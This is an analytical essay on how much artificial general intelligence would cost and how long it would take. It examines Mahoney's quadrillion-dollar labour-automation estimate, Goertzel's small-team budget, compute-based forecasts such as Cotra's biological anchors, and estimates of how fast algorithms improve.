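# What a general AI system would cost and how long it would take: judging very large, long-range engineering estimates

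## The quadrillion-dollar claim and what "cost" can mean

A general AI system, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Developers and economists have made many estimates of its cost, and these vary enormously. In *What would it take to move rapidly*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) budgeted $25 million for a first, childlike version. In *The Future of AI*, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney (2025) puts the cost of automating human labour with AI at one quadrillion dollars, which is 40 million times as much. To judge either number, we first need to know what it covers, because people use "the cost of AGI" to mean at least four different things.

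### Mahoney's estimate

Mahoney's main field is text compression, which means storing a text in less space without losing any of it. Compression is linked to AI through prediction. A program that can guess the next character of a text has to store only the corrections to its guesses, so better predictions make smaller files. Mahoney started PAQ, a series of compression programs based on neural networks, in 2000. Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark, a public ranking of such programs, followed in 2006 and is the basis of the Hutter Prize for efficient text prediction. In 1999 Mahoney had proposed that predicting text is all a machine needs to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from written conversation whether the other party is human. That was good judgment, given what language models can now do after learning to predict text, but it doesn't make the price right. Unlike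 a compression score, the cost of replacing the world's workforce can't yet be measured.

Mahoney dates the estimate to 2013 and says that most of the money would go on collecting what each person knows. Mahoney adds that this may be obvious by now, since three years of AI have not yet noticeably affected the job market. A very high cost would explain the lack of effect, but so would a cost a hundred times lower, or employers who are slow to change.

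Mahoney suggested in 2008 that the job could take up to three decades. In a discussion thread with the programmer Joel Pitt (2011) and others, Mahoney wrote that even Bill Gates would not have enough money to build AGI, and expected "decades of global effort".

The quadrillion-dollar figure is a price for fully automating labour, with machines doing all the work people now do for pay. Mahoney says explicitly that it covers several billion human-level intelligences, not one. If "several" means five, each costs $200,000, or a few years' pay for a skilled worker in a rich country, which makes the total seem much less strange.

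The total is still enormous. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so Mahoney's figure equals about eight years of world output. The IMF's estimate at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, is $222.8 trillion, which makes the quadrillion equal to about four and a half years of output. Spread over three decades, the total would be about $33 trillion a year, a little more than a quarter of 2026 output at market rates.

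Mahoney's own yardstick is what people earn for work that machines cannot do. Mahoney put this at $60 trillion a year in 2011 and at $87 trillion in February 2019, in *The future of AGI* (2019), a mailing-list exchange with Goertzel. These figures look like total output rather than wages, since the IMF puts world output in 2018 at $87.2 trillion. The economist Anton Korinek, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, puts labour's share of output at two thirds. If that holds worldwide, people will earn about $84 trillion in 2026, and the quadrillion is worth twelve years of their pay instead of eight, which is a small correction for an estimate of this size.

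### Four things called "the cost of AGI"

The narrowest meaning is the cost of one training run, the computation that produces a finished AI model from data. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) priced the computing for the final training run of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. The cost grew by about half an order of magnitude (slightly more than a factor of three) a year. A price for the final run excludes earlier experiments and the pay of the staff who designed it.

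World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* uses a slower growth rate of 2.4 to 2.6 times a year, from later work by Cottier and colleagues (2024). Projecting from the largest models of late 2023, it puts the cost of a single training run at $60 billion in 2030. Another five years at that rate would bring the cost to nearly $6 trillion, which the article rejects as implausible. Extrapolations like these are very sensitive to the growth rate. Over seven years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies a cost by about 600, while the older Epoch AI rate multiplies it by about 3,000.

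A developer who asks what AGI costs usually means the broader cost of all the research and engineering up to the first system that works. Goertzel's $25 million is an estimate of this kind. Goertzel wanted 33 people, most of them programmers, at an average of $130,000 a year each including overheads, or $4.3 million a year in total. Hardware and an office would bring that to about $5 million a year, and Goertzel assumed the work would take five years. Hiring in Brazil or China could cut the total to between $10 million and $13 million, while hiring in Silicon Valley would raise it to $35 million. The money would pay for an "AGI toddler", a system controlling a robot or a character in a virtual world, which its makers would then teach and study.

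Even a fully adult first system could have running costs too high for it to replace workers. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, suggested a test for human-level AI. The machine must do at least as well as the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, with no more than six months of training for each and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine could pass while costing $200,000 an hour to do the work of a $20-an-hour clerk. Its makers would have built human-level AI, but almost all the expense of automating clerical work would remain.

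The computers and power needed to run AI widely are a separate cost. *We could hit a wall* (2026), a Guardian article, estimates the datacentre spending now under way at $2.9 trillion. This is only a rough stand-in for what a general AI system would need, because the money pays for today's AI and some of the machines will train models as well as run them.

Running one copy of an AGI might take very little hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) treats running separately from training, and considers a system as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, after a few years of work on its efficiency. The paper's answer starts with "I don't know" and then gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run such a system. If that is right and such a computer costs $4,000, five billion of them would cost $20 trillion before electricity,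 or 2% of Mahoney's quadrillion. Nearly all of the quadrillion would then have to come from something other than hardware.

In its widest meaning, "cost" covers the full automation of labour, and Mahoney's figure for that is about 350 times the datacentre estimate and 17,000 times the projected cost of a training run in 2030. Mahoney has never thought that writing the software was the expensive part. The 2008 design is a network of many specialist programs, with an index that passes each message to a specialist that can handle it. In July 2011 Mahoney called designing and coding its infrastructure "tiny but influential" next to the cost of the human knowledge and the computers. Mahoney compared this work to the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the standards on which the Web runs, which one person wrote in six weeks and which account for very little of the Web's total cost.

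Goertzel's estimate of $25 million and Mahoney's of a quadrillion dollars could both be correct, because Goertzel's is for a system with a toddler's abilities and Mahoney's is for one that could do the work of a workforce. But the difference in definitions doesn't explain the whole gap.

Some of it is a real disagreement about how much more would have to be spent once a first system exists. In a comment under the 2010 post, Goertzel wrote that going from a toddler's level to a Nobel-winning scientist's might not take much longer. In 2019 he also rejected Mahoney's premise that machines can gather human knowledge only as fast as people speak or type.

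### Ranges and price years

Mahoney's quadrillion is a point estimate, a single number with no statement of how far off it might be. A range gives a low and a high value, ideally with the probability that the truth lies between them. Epoch AI warned that the true costs in its study could be several times larger or smaller, even though the training runs it studied had already happened. Nobody has yet automated all labour, so a margin of ten times either way on the quadrillion seems modest. That margin gives a range from $100 trillion, less than one year of world output, to $10 quadrillion, almost eighty years of it. The world could conceivably finance the low figure over a couple of decades, but it could not finance the high one at the economy's present size.

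A margin that wide also makes the single number's meaning unclear. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be $100 trillion, $1 quadrillion or $10 quadrillion. The middle value is $1 quadrillion, but the average is $3.7 quadrillion because the largest cost is so much bigger than the other two. People who give a best guess often mean something like the middle value, while anyone budgeting for many such projects would need the average.

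A sum of money also needs a price year, the year whose prices it uses. Mahoney made the estimate in 2013 and repeated the same round number in 2025. According to the IMF, world output averaged $73.8 trillion a year over 2008–17. A quadrillion dollars is more than thirteen years of output at that rate, but only eight years at the 2026 rate. Growth and inflation have made the sum about two fifths smaller relative to the economy, without any change in the work it is supposed to pay for.

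Correcting for general inflation is not enough, because the prices of the things an AI project buys change at different rates. According to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, hardware efficiency limited AI more than anything else over the past seventy years. Computing only recently became cheap enough for a burst of investment to close the remaining gap. An estimate made up mostly of computing therefore falls over time. Mahoney's estimate consists mostly of the hours people would spend passing on what they know, which become more expensive as wages rise.

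### Inside and outside views

Goertzel's budget is a clear case of an inside view, an estimate built up from the details of the project itself. It has lines for salaries and equipment, which anyone can check, but none for research that fails. Goertzel acknowledged this risk, writing that timing is hard to estimate for any software project and that several problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis, remained unsolved. He also allowed that the toddler might take seven or eight years. Eight years at $5 million a year would cost $40 million, but the headline figure stayed at $25 million.

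Taking an outside view means judging a plan by how similar projects turned out instead of by its details. Mahoney leans toward this view in *The future of AGI* when criticizing OpenCog, the open-source software in which Goertzel's team was building the design. In a 2011 timeline, OpenCog was to reach "full-on human level AGI" in 2019–2021. By early 2019, Mahoney wrote, two of its main components had never got beyond toy problems, its language component was brittle, and investors and developers had lost interest. Goertzel agreed that progress, like funding, had been slower than hoped. OpenCog is a poor test of the $25 million budget because nobody ever supplied the money in the form Goertzel asked for.

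Goertzel replied that neural networks had also disappointed their inventors in the 1960s and early 1970s, and still looked far from success when he taught them in the 1990s. They worked once the money and the hardware came. Mahoney and Goertzel both argued from the past but reached opposite conclusions because they compared OpenCog with different things. Forecasters call the past cases used for such a comparison a reference class, and some use the overruns in that class to correct a project's own estimate.

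Mahoney's quadrillion-dollar estimate is an inside view, which adds up the knowledge and equipment that automation would need. Its arithmetic can be compared with estimates of how much computing AI requires and with what companies have spent. The outside evidence comes from the histories of large AI programmes, statistics on overruns in big projects, and the record of long-range technology forecasts. How far this evidence applies depends on which past projects a general AI system resembles.

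## How the quadrillion-dollar figure is derived

In *The future of AGI*, Mahoney names hardware, software and human knowledge as the three components of AGI. Knowledge is the largest item because, by Mahoney's estimate, a machine would have to collect a billion bits from each person at the speed of speech or typing.

On the AGI mailing list, Mahoney has offered two pieces of evidence for the total: computer simulations from a 1998 master's thesis, which showed that an index spread across many machines could keep working as it grew, and an analysis of self-improvement by an AI that has no contact with the outside world. Both bear on whether Mahoney's design, or a shortcut around it, would work, but neither includes a cost estimate, so the case for the total rests on its arithmetic. Mahoney also grants that cheaper routes to AGI may exist.

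### Software and hardware

Software adds almost nothing to the total, even under pessimistic assumptions. In a 2019 message, Mahoney estimates that a programmer writes ten lines of code a day, a rate unchanged since 1950, and equates a person's DNA with 300 million lines. If an AGI needed a program that long, writing it would take 30 million programmer-days, or 120,000 years of work at 250 days a year. At the $130,000 a year that Goertzel budgeted for each employee, that work would cost about $16 billion, roughly one sixty-thousandth of a quadrillion dollars. This cost would arise only once, because everyone could then copy the code.

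So it hardly matters to the total that the ten-lines premise is out of date. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* lists one-off scripts among the jobs that AI typically does far more cheaply than people.

Hardware is a bigger problem for the estimate. In the same message, Mahoney wrote that a brain performs 10^25 operations over a lifetime, using 10^-15 joules for each, and that transistors are a million times less efficient. On those figures, a brain uses 10^10 joules in a lifetime, or about 2,800 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $280 at ten cents each. Transistors would need $280 million worth of electricity to do the same. For 7.2 billion people, about the world's population in 2013, the electricity would cost $2 quintillion, or 2,000 times Mahoney's whole estimate, not including the computers. Even if the machines ran only for the working hours of a forty-year career,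 about a ninth of a lifetime, the electricity would cost more than $200 quadrillion.

Knowledge can be the largest item only if computing becomes far cheaper than Mahoney believed it was in 2019, or if a machine can do a person's job with far less computation than a brain performs. Mahoney did expect cheaper computing, arguing that transistors were close to their smallest possible size but that nanotechnology and biological computing would eventually replace them. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer would be enough, which lends some support to the idea that machines need less computation than Mahoney's figures imply. Either way, the quadrillion-dollar figure depends on a large assumption about hardware, although Mahoney presents it as mostly a price for knowledge.

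### Rebuilding the knowledge term

The calculation below is a reconstruction based on figures from Mahoney's writings and the population in 2013. Mahoney's own calculation that year may have been different.

The gigabit figure comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who used the rates at which people learn and forget to estimate in 1986 that a person's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. How long it takes to say that much depends on how much information speech carries. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2009) starts from experiments by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who asked people to guess a text one character at a time. English is so predictable that each character carried only 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Mahoney repeated the game with computer models whose predictions were known exactly, and settled on about one bit per character.

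That figure has held up well. By 2023 the best program on Mahoney's benchmark could shrink a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 107 megabytes, or 0.86 bits per character, although the file includes formatting code that compresses easily.

People speak at about 150 words a minute. With six characters to a word, counting the space, that is 15 characters or 15 bits a second. The rest is multiplication:

- One billion bits at 15 bits a second take about 18,500 hours.
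- At $5 an hour, 18,500 hours cost about $93,000.
- For 7.2 billion people, the cost is about $670 trillion, or $0.67 quadrillion.

The $5 also has a basis in Mahoney's writing. In April 2008 Mahoney put the cost of human labour at $10,000 a year worldwide, growing by 3% to 4% a year. That is $5 an hour over 2,000 working hours. Five years of growth would raise the rate to about $6 by 2013 and the total to $0.8 quadrillion, which is close enough to round to one quadrillion.

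The hourly rate matters less than it seems to. Since 18,500 hours is a little over nine years of full-time work, the reconstruction amounts to about nine years' pay for everyone, whatever the rate. Using the IMF's figure for world output in 2026 in place of everyone's annual pay gives $1.2 quadrillion. The 2013 figure was a little high, but the population and its earnings had grown by 2025, so Mahoney could repeat it then without being far out.

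Saving the entire $87 trillion wage bill Mahoney gives for 2019 would return 8.7% a year on a quadrillion dollars, and more in later years because the bill was growing. Investors accept lower returns than that, so the price could be worth paying. But this is only an estimate of what buyers might be willing to pay for full automation, which could be far more than it costs to provide.

### Which input carries the result

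The reconstruction multiplies its inputs together, so an error of a factor of two in any one of them changes the total by a factor of two. The inputs differ in how wrong each could be. The table shows the total when each input is changed on its own.

| Input | Value in the reconstruction | Alternative | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per character | 1 bit | 0.6 bits | $1.1 quadrillion |
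| | | 1.3 bits | $0.5 quadrillion |
| Speed | 150 words a minute, spoken | 50 words a minute, typed | $2 quadrillion |
| Pay | $5 an hour | $20 an hour | $2.7 quadrillion |
| People | 7.2 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.33 quadrillion |
| Knowledge per person | 1 billion bits | 100 billion bits | $67 quadrillion |
| Share of knowledge unique to the person | 100% | 10% | $67 trillion |
| | | 1% | $6.7 trillion |
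| | | 0.1% | $0.67 trillion |

Speech, pay and population could each change the total by a factor of two to four, while the two inputs that describe what people know could change it by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

Several other estimates seem to support Landauer's figure of a billion bits. Mahoney estimates that someone who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, which compresses to a billion bits. (Three hours a day at speaking speed for seventy years would be closer to four gigabytes, but conversations have pauses.) Alan Turing guessed in 1950 that a machine with a billion bits of memory would pass his test. According to the Hutter Prize's website, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the prize's gigabyte of Wikipedia text contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult has.

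These confirmations are weaker than they look. Turing did not explain how he got his number. The Hutter Prize took its file from Mahoney's benchmark, and Mahoney had used Landauer's and Turing's figures to justify the benchmark's size. The gigabyte of language is how much a person takes in over a lifetime, while Landauer was estimating how much a person remembers.

Estimates based on the brain itself are much higher. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* allows for up to 100 billion bits of learned information. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) says the brain probably stores 10 to 100 terabytes, which is at least 80,000 times Landauer's figure. At 15 bits a second, conveying even 10 terabytes would take about 170,000 years of nonstop talking, so nobody could have learned that much by listening or could pass it on by speaking.

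Storage is cheap. AI Impacts put the cost of enough storage for a whole brain at $300 to $3,000, and at that rate a gigabit costs less than a cent. Almost all of the cost in Mahoney's scheme comes from collecting knowledge from people.

A billion bits is a reasonable figure for a price based on speech, but how much of that is unique to one person is far less certain. Two nurses on the same ward both know English, anatomy, how to take a pulse and where the hospital keeps its dressings. If a machine can learn all that from one of them, it needs to learn from the other only what the first didn't know. Knowledge common to everybody costs $93,000 to collect, once, for the entire world, and knowledge shared by ten colleagues costs a tenth as much per head as knowledge only one person has. Mahoney makes no deduction for overlap in his short accounts of 2019 and 2025, and the full quadrillion is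 right only if there is hardly any.

There is an argument for leaving the deduction out. In a 2011 discussion of the distributed design, Mahoney pointed out that a machine can compress many similar messages and store them in very little space, but people still have to spend time on each one at full length. A person who talks without knowing what the machine already has will spend most of the 18,500 hours repeating what others have said. To save those hours, the machine must work out what it is missing and ask for that. This was a lot to expect of a computer in 2011. A language model trained on a nursing textbook can at least start by asking a nurse about the ward.

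The time an experienced recruit takes to settle into a new job is a rough guide to the size of the unique share, since recruits already have the common knowledge. If it takes six months, or 1,000 hours, then at $5 an hour for 7.2 billion people the unique share would cost $36 trillion, about 5% of the reconstructed total. Recruits spend most of those hours working, not listening to explanations. If explanations take up a tenth of the time, the cost falls to $3.6 trillion. These are guesses, but it is hard to find an assumption about ordinary jobs that brings the figure back up to a quadrillion.

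### Goertzel's objection

When Mahoney set out the speaking-speed premise in 2019, Goertzel replied in *The future of AGI* that it "obviously makes no sense". He argued that face-recognition software had learned from large numbers of photographs at once, not from people's descriptions of faces. Once programs could handle language well enough, he said, they would learn by reading the Web, without people having to type in the knowledge. He accepted that AGI would need a great deal of hardware, but thought Mahoney was underrating what better algorithms could do.

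Developers have since trained language models this way, on text people had already written. According to MIT FutureTech, this first required the internet, a massive population of users contributing text to it, and computers cheap enough for ordinary people in developed countries to own. Typing speed did limit how fast that text accumulated, but users wrote it over decades for their own reasons, and AI developers did not pay them by the hour.

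In 2009 Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn a language purely from unlabelled text, but preferred that approach to hand-coding, which had failed for fifty years. Mahoney's example of hand-coding was Cyc, a project that had spent 22 years writing down common-sense knowledge as rules. Mahoney also argued that a machine could learn from text anything that a written test could check. For example, a blind person can tell you the colour of the sky, and a Google search could also give the answer, because it found more pages containing "the sky is blue" than "the sky is green". Language models have since shown that a program can learn a language from unlabelled text.

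Goertzel was right about how machines would get most of their knowledge. It is less clear that this refutes the quadrillion-dollar estimate, because the Web holds surprisingly little by Mahoney's measure. A large modern model is trained on roughly ten trillion words. At a billion characters per person, that is as much as 60,000 people could say, and dictating it at $5 an hour would cost less than $6 billion. Mahoney's scheme calls for the knowledge of 7.2 billion people, so by this measure the training set contains less than a thousandth of one percent of what the scheme requires.

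Models can do a great deal after reading only a small part of what people know. Someone who agrees with Goertzel will conclude that people's knowledge overlaps enormously, while a supporter of Mahoney's view will answer that people still have jobs because of the part models haven't read. One can test this by giving a capable model a particular job, along with the documents and few weeks of instruction that a new employee would get. If the model does the job, the share of knowledge unique to each person is small, and the system would cost less to build.

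### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* makes an argument that supports Mahoney's side, though it addresses a different question. In chess, better algorithms and more computing power always produce a stronger player, because the rules are simple and both sides can see the whole board. Running an organisation or inventing a technology depends at least as much on knowledge, and one piece of knowledge can't replace another. For example, a machine couldn't work out which of a firm's suppliers delivers late, even from every management textbook.

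Local knowledge of this sort fits Mahoney's calculation best. An employee could dictate it, although much of it is already in emails and order records, which a machine could read without taking up anyone's time. It also goes out of date as suppliers, staff and customers change, so a firm would have to keep collecting it for as long as it stayed in business, which a one-off price leaves out.

People keep other knowledge private. A company won't dictate its trade secrets for $5 an hour, and a doctor may have no right to pass on what patients have said. The price of such knowledge depends on what its owner would lose by sharing it, which could be far more than the hourly wage, or close to zero for someone with nothing to fear. People also leave some knowledge unpublished out of professional caution. Laboratory scientists, for instance, often mention rules of thumb in conversation that they would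 never publish without proof.

The calculation doesn't work for tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Mahoney gives the examples of swimming, recognising a particular face and recognising a new smell, and excludes them because no written test could detect them. That is reasonable if the aim is to pass the Turing test, but not if it is to estimate the cost of automating all labour, since many jobs depend on manual and visual skills. Machines can acquire some of these skills from recordings, as they did with recognising faces, or by practice. Neither method depends on how fast people talk, and the cost per bit could be much higher or much lower than a figure based on a speaker's wage.

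Copying also changes the sum, because once one copy of a model has learned a trade, every copy has it, while people each have to learn it for themselves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* judges automation by whether an AI system can do a task for less than the workers' wages, and the system's cost per task depends on how widely its owners can use it. If a training run costs $60 billion, the sum projected earlier for 2030, and a billion copies of the model go to work, each copy's share is $60. The cost of local instruction can't be spread this way. A hundred hours of a supervisor's time at $40 an hour costs $4,000 for each different post, and a firm with unusual methods has nobody to share that with.

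So Mahoney is right that some of the cost grows with the number of jobs, however good the general model is. But employers already pay this cost whenever they hire someone, and again when that person leaves, whereas a machine's knowledge of the job would stay with the firm.

The economist Restrepo (2025) goes further and leaves out knowledge collection. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, a machine needs only computing power to do any valuable work, and wages settle at the value of the computing that would replace the worker. As computing grows, the economy automates all "bottleneck" work, the tasks without which growth would slow. People may keep doing some of the other work indefinitely. If so, nobody will need to collect a gigabit from each of the 7.2 billion people, because automating the last jobs wouldn't be worthwhile.

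### What the job market can tell us

In 2019, Mahoney wrote that the $87 trillion was still growing by 3% to 4% a year despite predictions that machines would take people's jobs. He made a similar point much later, when he wrote that AI had yet to "put a dent" in the job market. By the IMF's figures, world output has grown faster since 2019, at about 4.7% a year before adjusting for inflation.

Total output is the wrong thing to measure, because it includes what the owners of machines earn and would keep rising even if AI were replacing workers quickly. In Restrepo's model, output grows with computing power while labour's share of it falls towards zero. Labour's share is therefore a better measure of AI's effect on workers than output or the number of people in work. Korinek's round figure of two thirds for that share, from Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*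 (2026), is too coarse to reveal a change of a few percentage points over three years.

The kinds of work that AI has taken on are more informative. AI Frontiers says AI is already much cheaper than people at transcription, routine translation and one-off scripts. These tasks depend on knowledge that millions of people share and have written down, and need very little that is specific to one workplace. Mahoney's premise predicts that AI would take on such work before work that depends on local and private knowledge. But in these cases the necessary knowledge cost almost nothing to obtain, which counts against including the cost of a full gigabit per person in the estimate.

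### The timeline of 2008

Mahoney's dates come from a separate argument, about the price of hardware. In April 2008 Mahoney told the AGI mailing list that AGI was at least 10 to 15 years away, or 30 if there were no shortcuts to simulating the brain. (The wording comes from another member's reply, which quotes Mahoney's message.) Mahoney used "AGI" to mean a machine that could do paid human work for less than the $10,000 a year that a human worker cost.

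The message gives two estimates of the computing required. Replicating a whole brain would take 10^15 bits of memory and 10^16 operations a second. Modelling language alone might take a thousandth of that, 10^12 bits and 10^13 operations a second, going by Mahoney's experience with text compression. Mahoney assumed that the cost of computing would keep halving every eighteen months to two years, as it had under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips. Cutting the cost by a factor of a thousand takes ten halvings, or 15 to 20 years. Adding the 10 to 15 years for the cheaper machine gives 25 to 35 years. Mahoney's estimate of 30 is in the middle of that range, though Mahoney may not have worked it out in quite this way.

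Ten to fifteen years from 2008 is 2018 to 2023. Mahoney's remark in December 2025 that "we have had AI for 3 years" puts its arrival in late 2022, within that range. The estimate was a very good guess about when computers would be powerful enough to model language well. It is harder to judge as a forecast of machines that could do all paid work, because "at least" sets no latest date. The 30-year version of the estimate ends in 2038.

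In 2019 Mahoney undercut the reasoning behind both dates. Clock speeds had stalled a decade earlier, so Mahoney described Moore's law as dead unless engineers could learn to compute by moving atoms instead of electrons. If computing had stopped getting cheaper, the factor of a thousand would have taken much longer than 20 years. The 2008 dates also leave no time for collecting knowledge, which became the main expense in the 2013 estimate. By the reconstruction, collecting it would take nine years if the whole population dictated full-time, or thirty years at an hour and forty minutes a day.

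Mahoney had also doubted that money could buy a shortcut. In September 2008 another list member suggested spending a billion dollars on many small projects to find the easy wins, and doubted that success would take as much as a trillion. Mahoney answered that researchers had found all the easy wins by the early 1960s and had mostly made incremental improvements since. Mahoney's list of those early wins included neural networks. Language models are neural networks, so the advance that fell within Mahoney's window came from an old idea that worked once there was enough computing power and text.

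## Estimates built on computing requirements

Most of Mahoney's quadrillion dollars would go to paying people to pass on what they know. Other forecasters have usually started with the computing required. They estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to produce a general AI system, divide by the number of operations a dollar buys to get the cost, and look for the year when somebody could afford it.

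### From operations to dollars and dates

The calculation needs four inputs, and Epoch AI offers an interactive model with a setting for each. R is the number of operations it would take to train the system with the algorithms of some base year. H is the number of operations a dollar buys. A is algorithmic progress, the factor by which better methods have cut the necessary computation since the base year. S is the most that anyone will spend on a single training run. The cost in any later year is then

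cost = R ÷ (H × A)

and the system becomes affordable in the first year when S is at least that large. In other words, S × H × A has to reach R. Forecasters call this product effective compute. In Open Philanthropy's version, by Tom Davidson, one operation with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020.

If S, H and A grow by steady yearly factors s, h and a, the wait is

years = log(R ÷ E) ÷ log(s × h × a)

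where E is the effective compute of the largest training run so far.

An error in the computing requirement, R, affects the estimated cost much more than the estimated date, because the date depends on the logarithm of R. If R is really a hundred times larger than the forecaster thought, the cost will also be a hundred times larger, but with effective compute growing tenfold a year, the date will be only two years later. An error in the growth rate affects the date more, because it applies to every year of the wait.

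### The brain as a measure

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. He based the figure on the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of any other part of the brain. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers had reached it by then, but human-level AI had not arrived.

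In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) explains the failure through an invented argument with Moravec. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn to write the algorithms, and how much computing an AGI needs at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two.

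The amount of computing the brain uses also doesn't establish how much is necessary. Neurons fire a few hundred times a second at most and make up for it by working in parallel, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but slow parallel machines generally can't imitate a fast serial one. So Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain uses, but a designer who doesn't know how could fail even with far more.

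Yudkowsky has Moravec reply that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years. That is a fair defence of the estimate of the brain's computing power, but it doesn't address the missing algorithms.

Cost estimates depend heavily on how much computation the brain is thought to perform. MIT FutureTech assumes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for $1.50 an hour and in practice performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that price, matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation would cost four cents an hour. Matching Mahoney's 2008 estimate, 10^16 operations a second, would cost $38 an hour. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which would cost between $380,000 and $3.8 million an hour. A machine that needed as much computation as a brain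 would be cheaper than any employee on the lowest estimate and too expensive for almost any job on the highest.

### Cotra's biological anchors

While Moravec compared running speeds, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model and when a developer could afford it. Copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When she released the work as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux.

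Cotra treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of "training" can produce general intelligence, and estimated that amount in six ways. The table below shows the typical requirement and weight for each, taken from Epoch AI's summary of the report. The last column, added here, gives the cost at MIT FutureTech's 2026 rate of $105 million per 10^26 operations.

| Anchor | What it counts | Operations, with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Cost on 2026 chips |
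|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | $10 billion |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | $100 trillion |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | $1 quadrillion |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | $30 quadrillion |
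| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | $10 quintillion |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% | $100 sextillion |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% of the probability for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. She considered the largest source of uncertainty to be the "horizon", which is roughly how much data a network must process before its trainers can tell whether a change improved it. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm, and that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time.

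Mahoney's estimate looks almost ordinary beside these totals, and the genome anchor happens to match it. But Cotra did not suggest that anyone would pay such sums. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold fall. She also expected better algorithms to halve the amount of computation required every two to three years. Spending on a single run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Cotra based that limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

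Together these inputs gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### How fast algorithms improve

The cost estimate from the medium-horizon anchor depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. With 2026 chips and 2020 algorithms, it is $30 quadrillion. If the necessary computation has halved every two and a half years since 2020, the cost is now about $6 quadrillion. If the computation has fallen by two thirds each year, the cost is about $40 trillion.

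Cotra's rate came mainly from Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained image-recognition programs released from 2012 to 2019 and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program. The newest needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can tune their methods against a simple image test but not against a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) quotes her as saying that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

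Cotra's rate, a halving every two and a half years, cuts a cost 16-fold in a decade. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold every year, or by a factor of about 60 million over ten years. If chip prices stayed the same, a training run that costs $1 trillion today would cost about $62 billion after ten years at Cotra's rate and about $16,500 at theirs.

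Ho and colleagues combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They assumed that

ability = k × log(operations) + b

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its LLaMA series. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, in computation.

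The sixfold figure depends on a value of k from just twelve models. The first two LLaMA generations give improvements of five and four times a year, while the third gives 20 times, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Allowing for statistical error as well, their range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50 times a year. Over ten years, that range covers anything from no reduction in the computing required to a reduction by a factor of about 10^17.

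It's also hard to believe that the computing needed to train a model could fall sixfold every year for ten years. A model like Claude Opus, which would cost about $105 million to train in 2026 by MIT FutureTech's estimate, would cost $1.74 in 2036 on the same chips, the price of 70 minutes on one H100. If the model still had to be trained on ten trillion words, it could use only about 165,000 operations per word, compared with ten trillion today. Developers would have to find a way to train it on a tiny fraction of the text.

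Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a more specific reason for doubt. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small models one at a time. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two each, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

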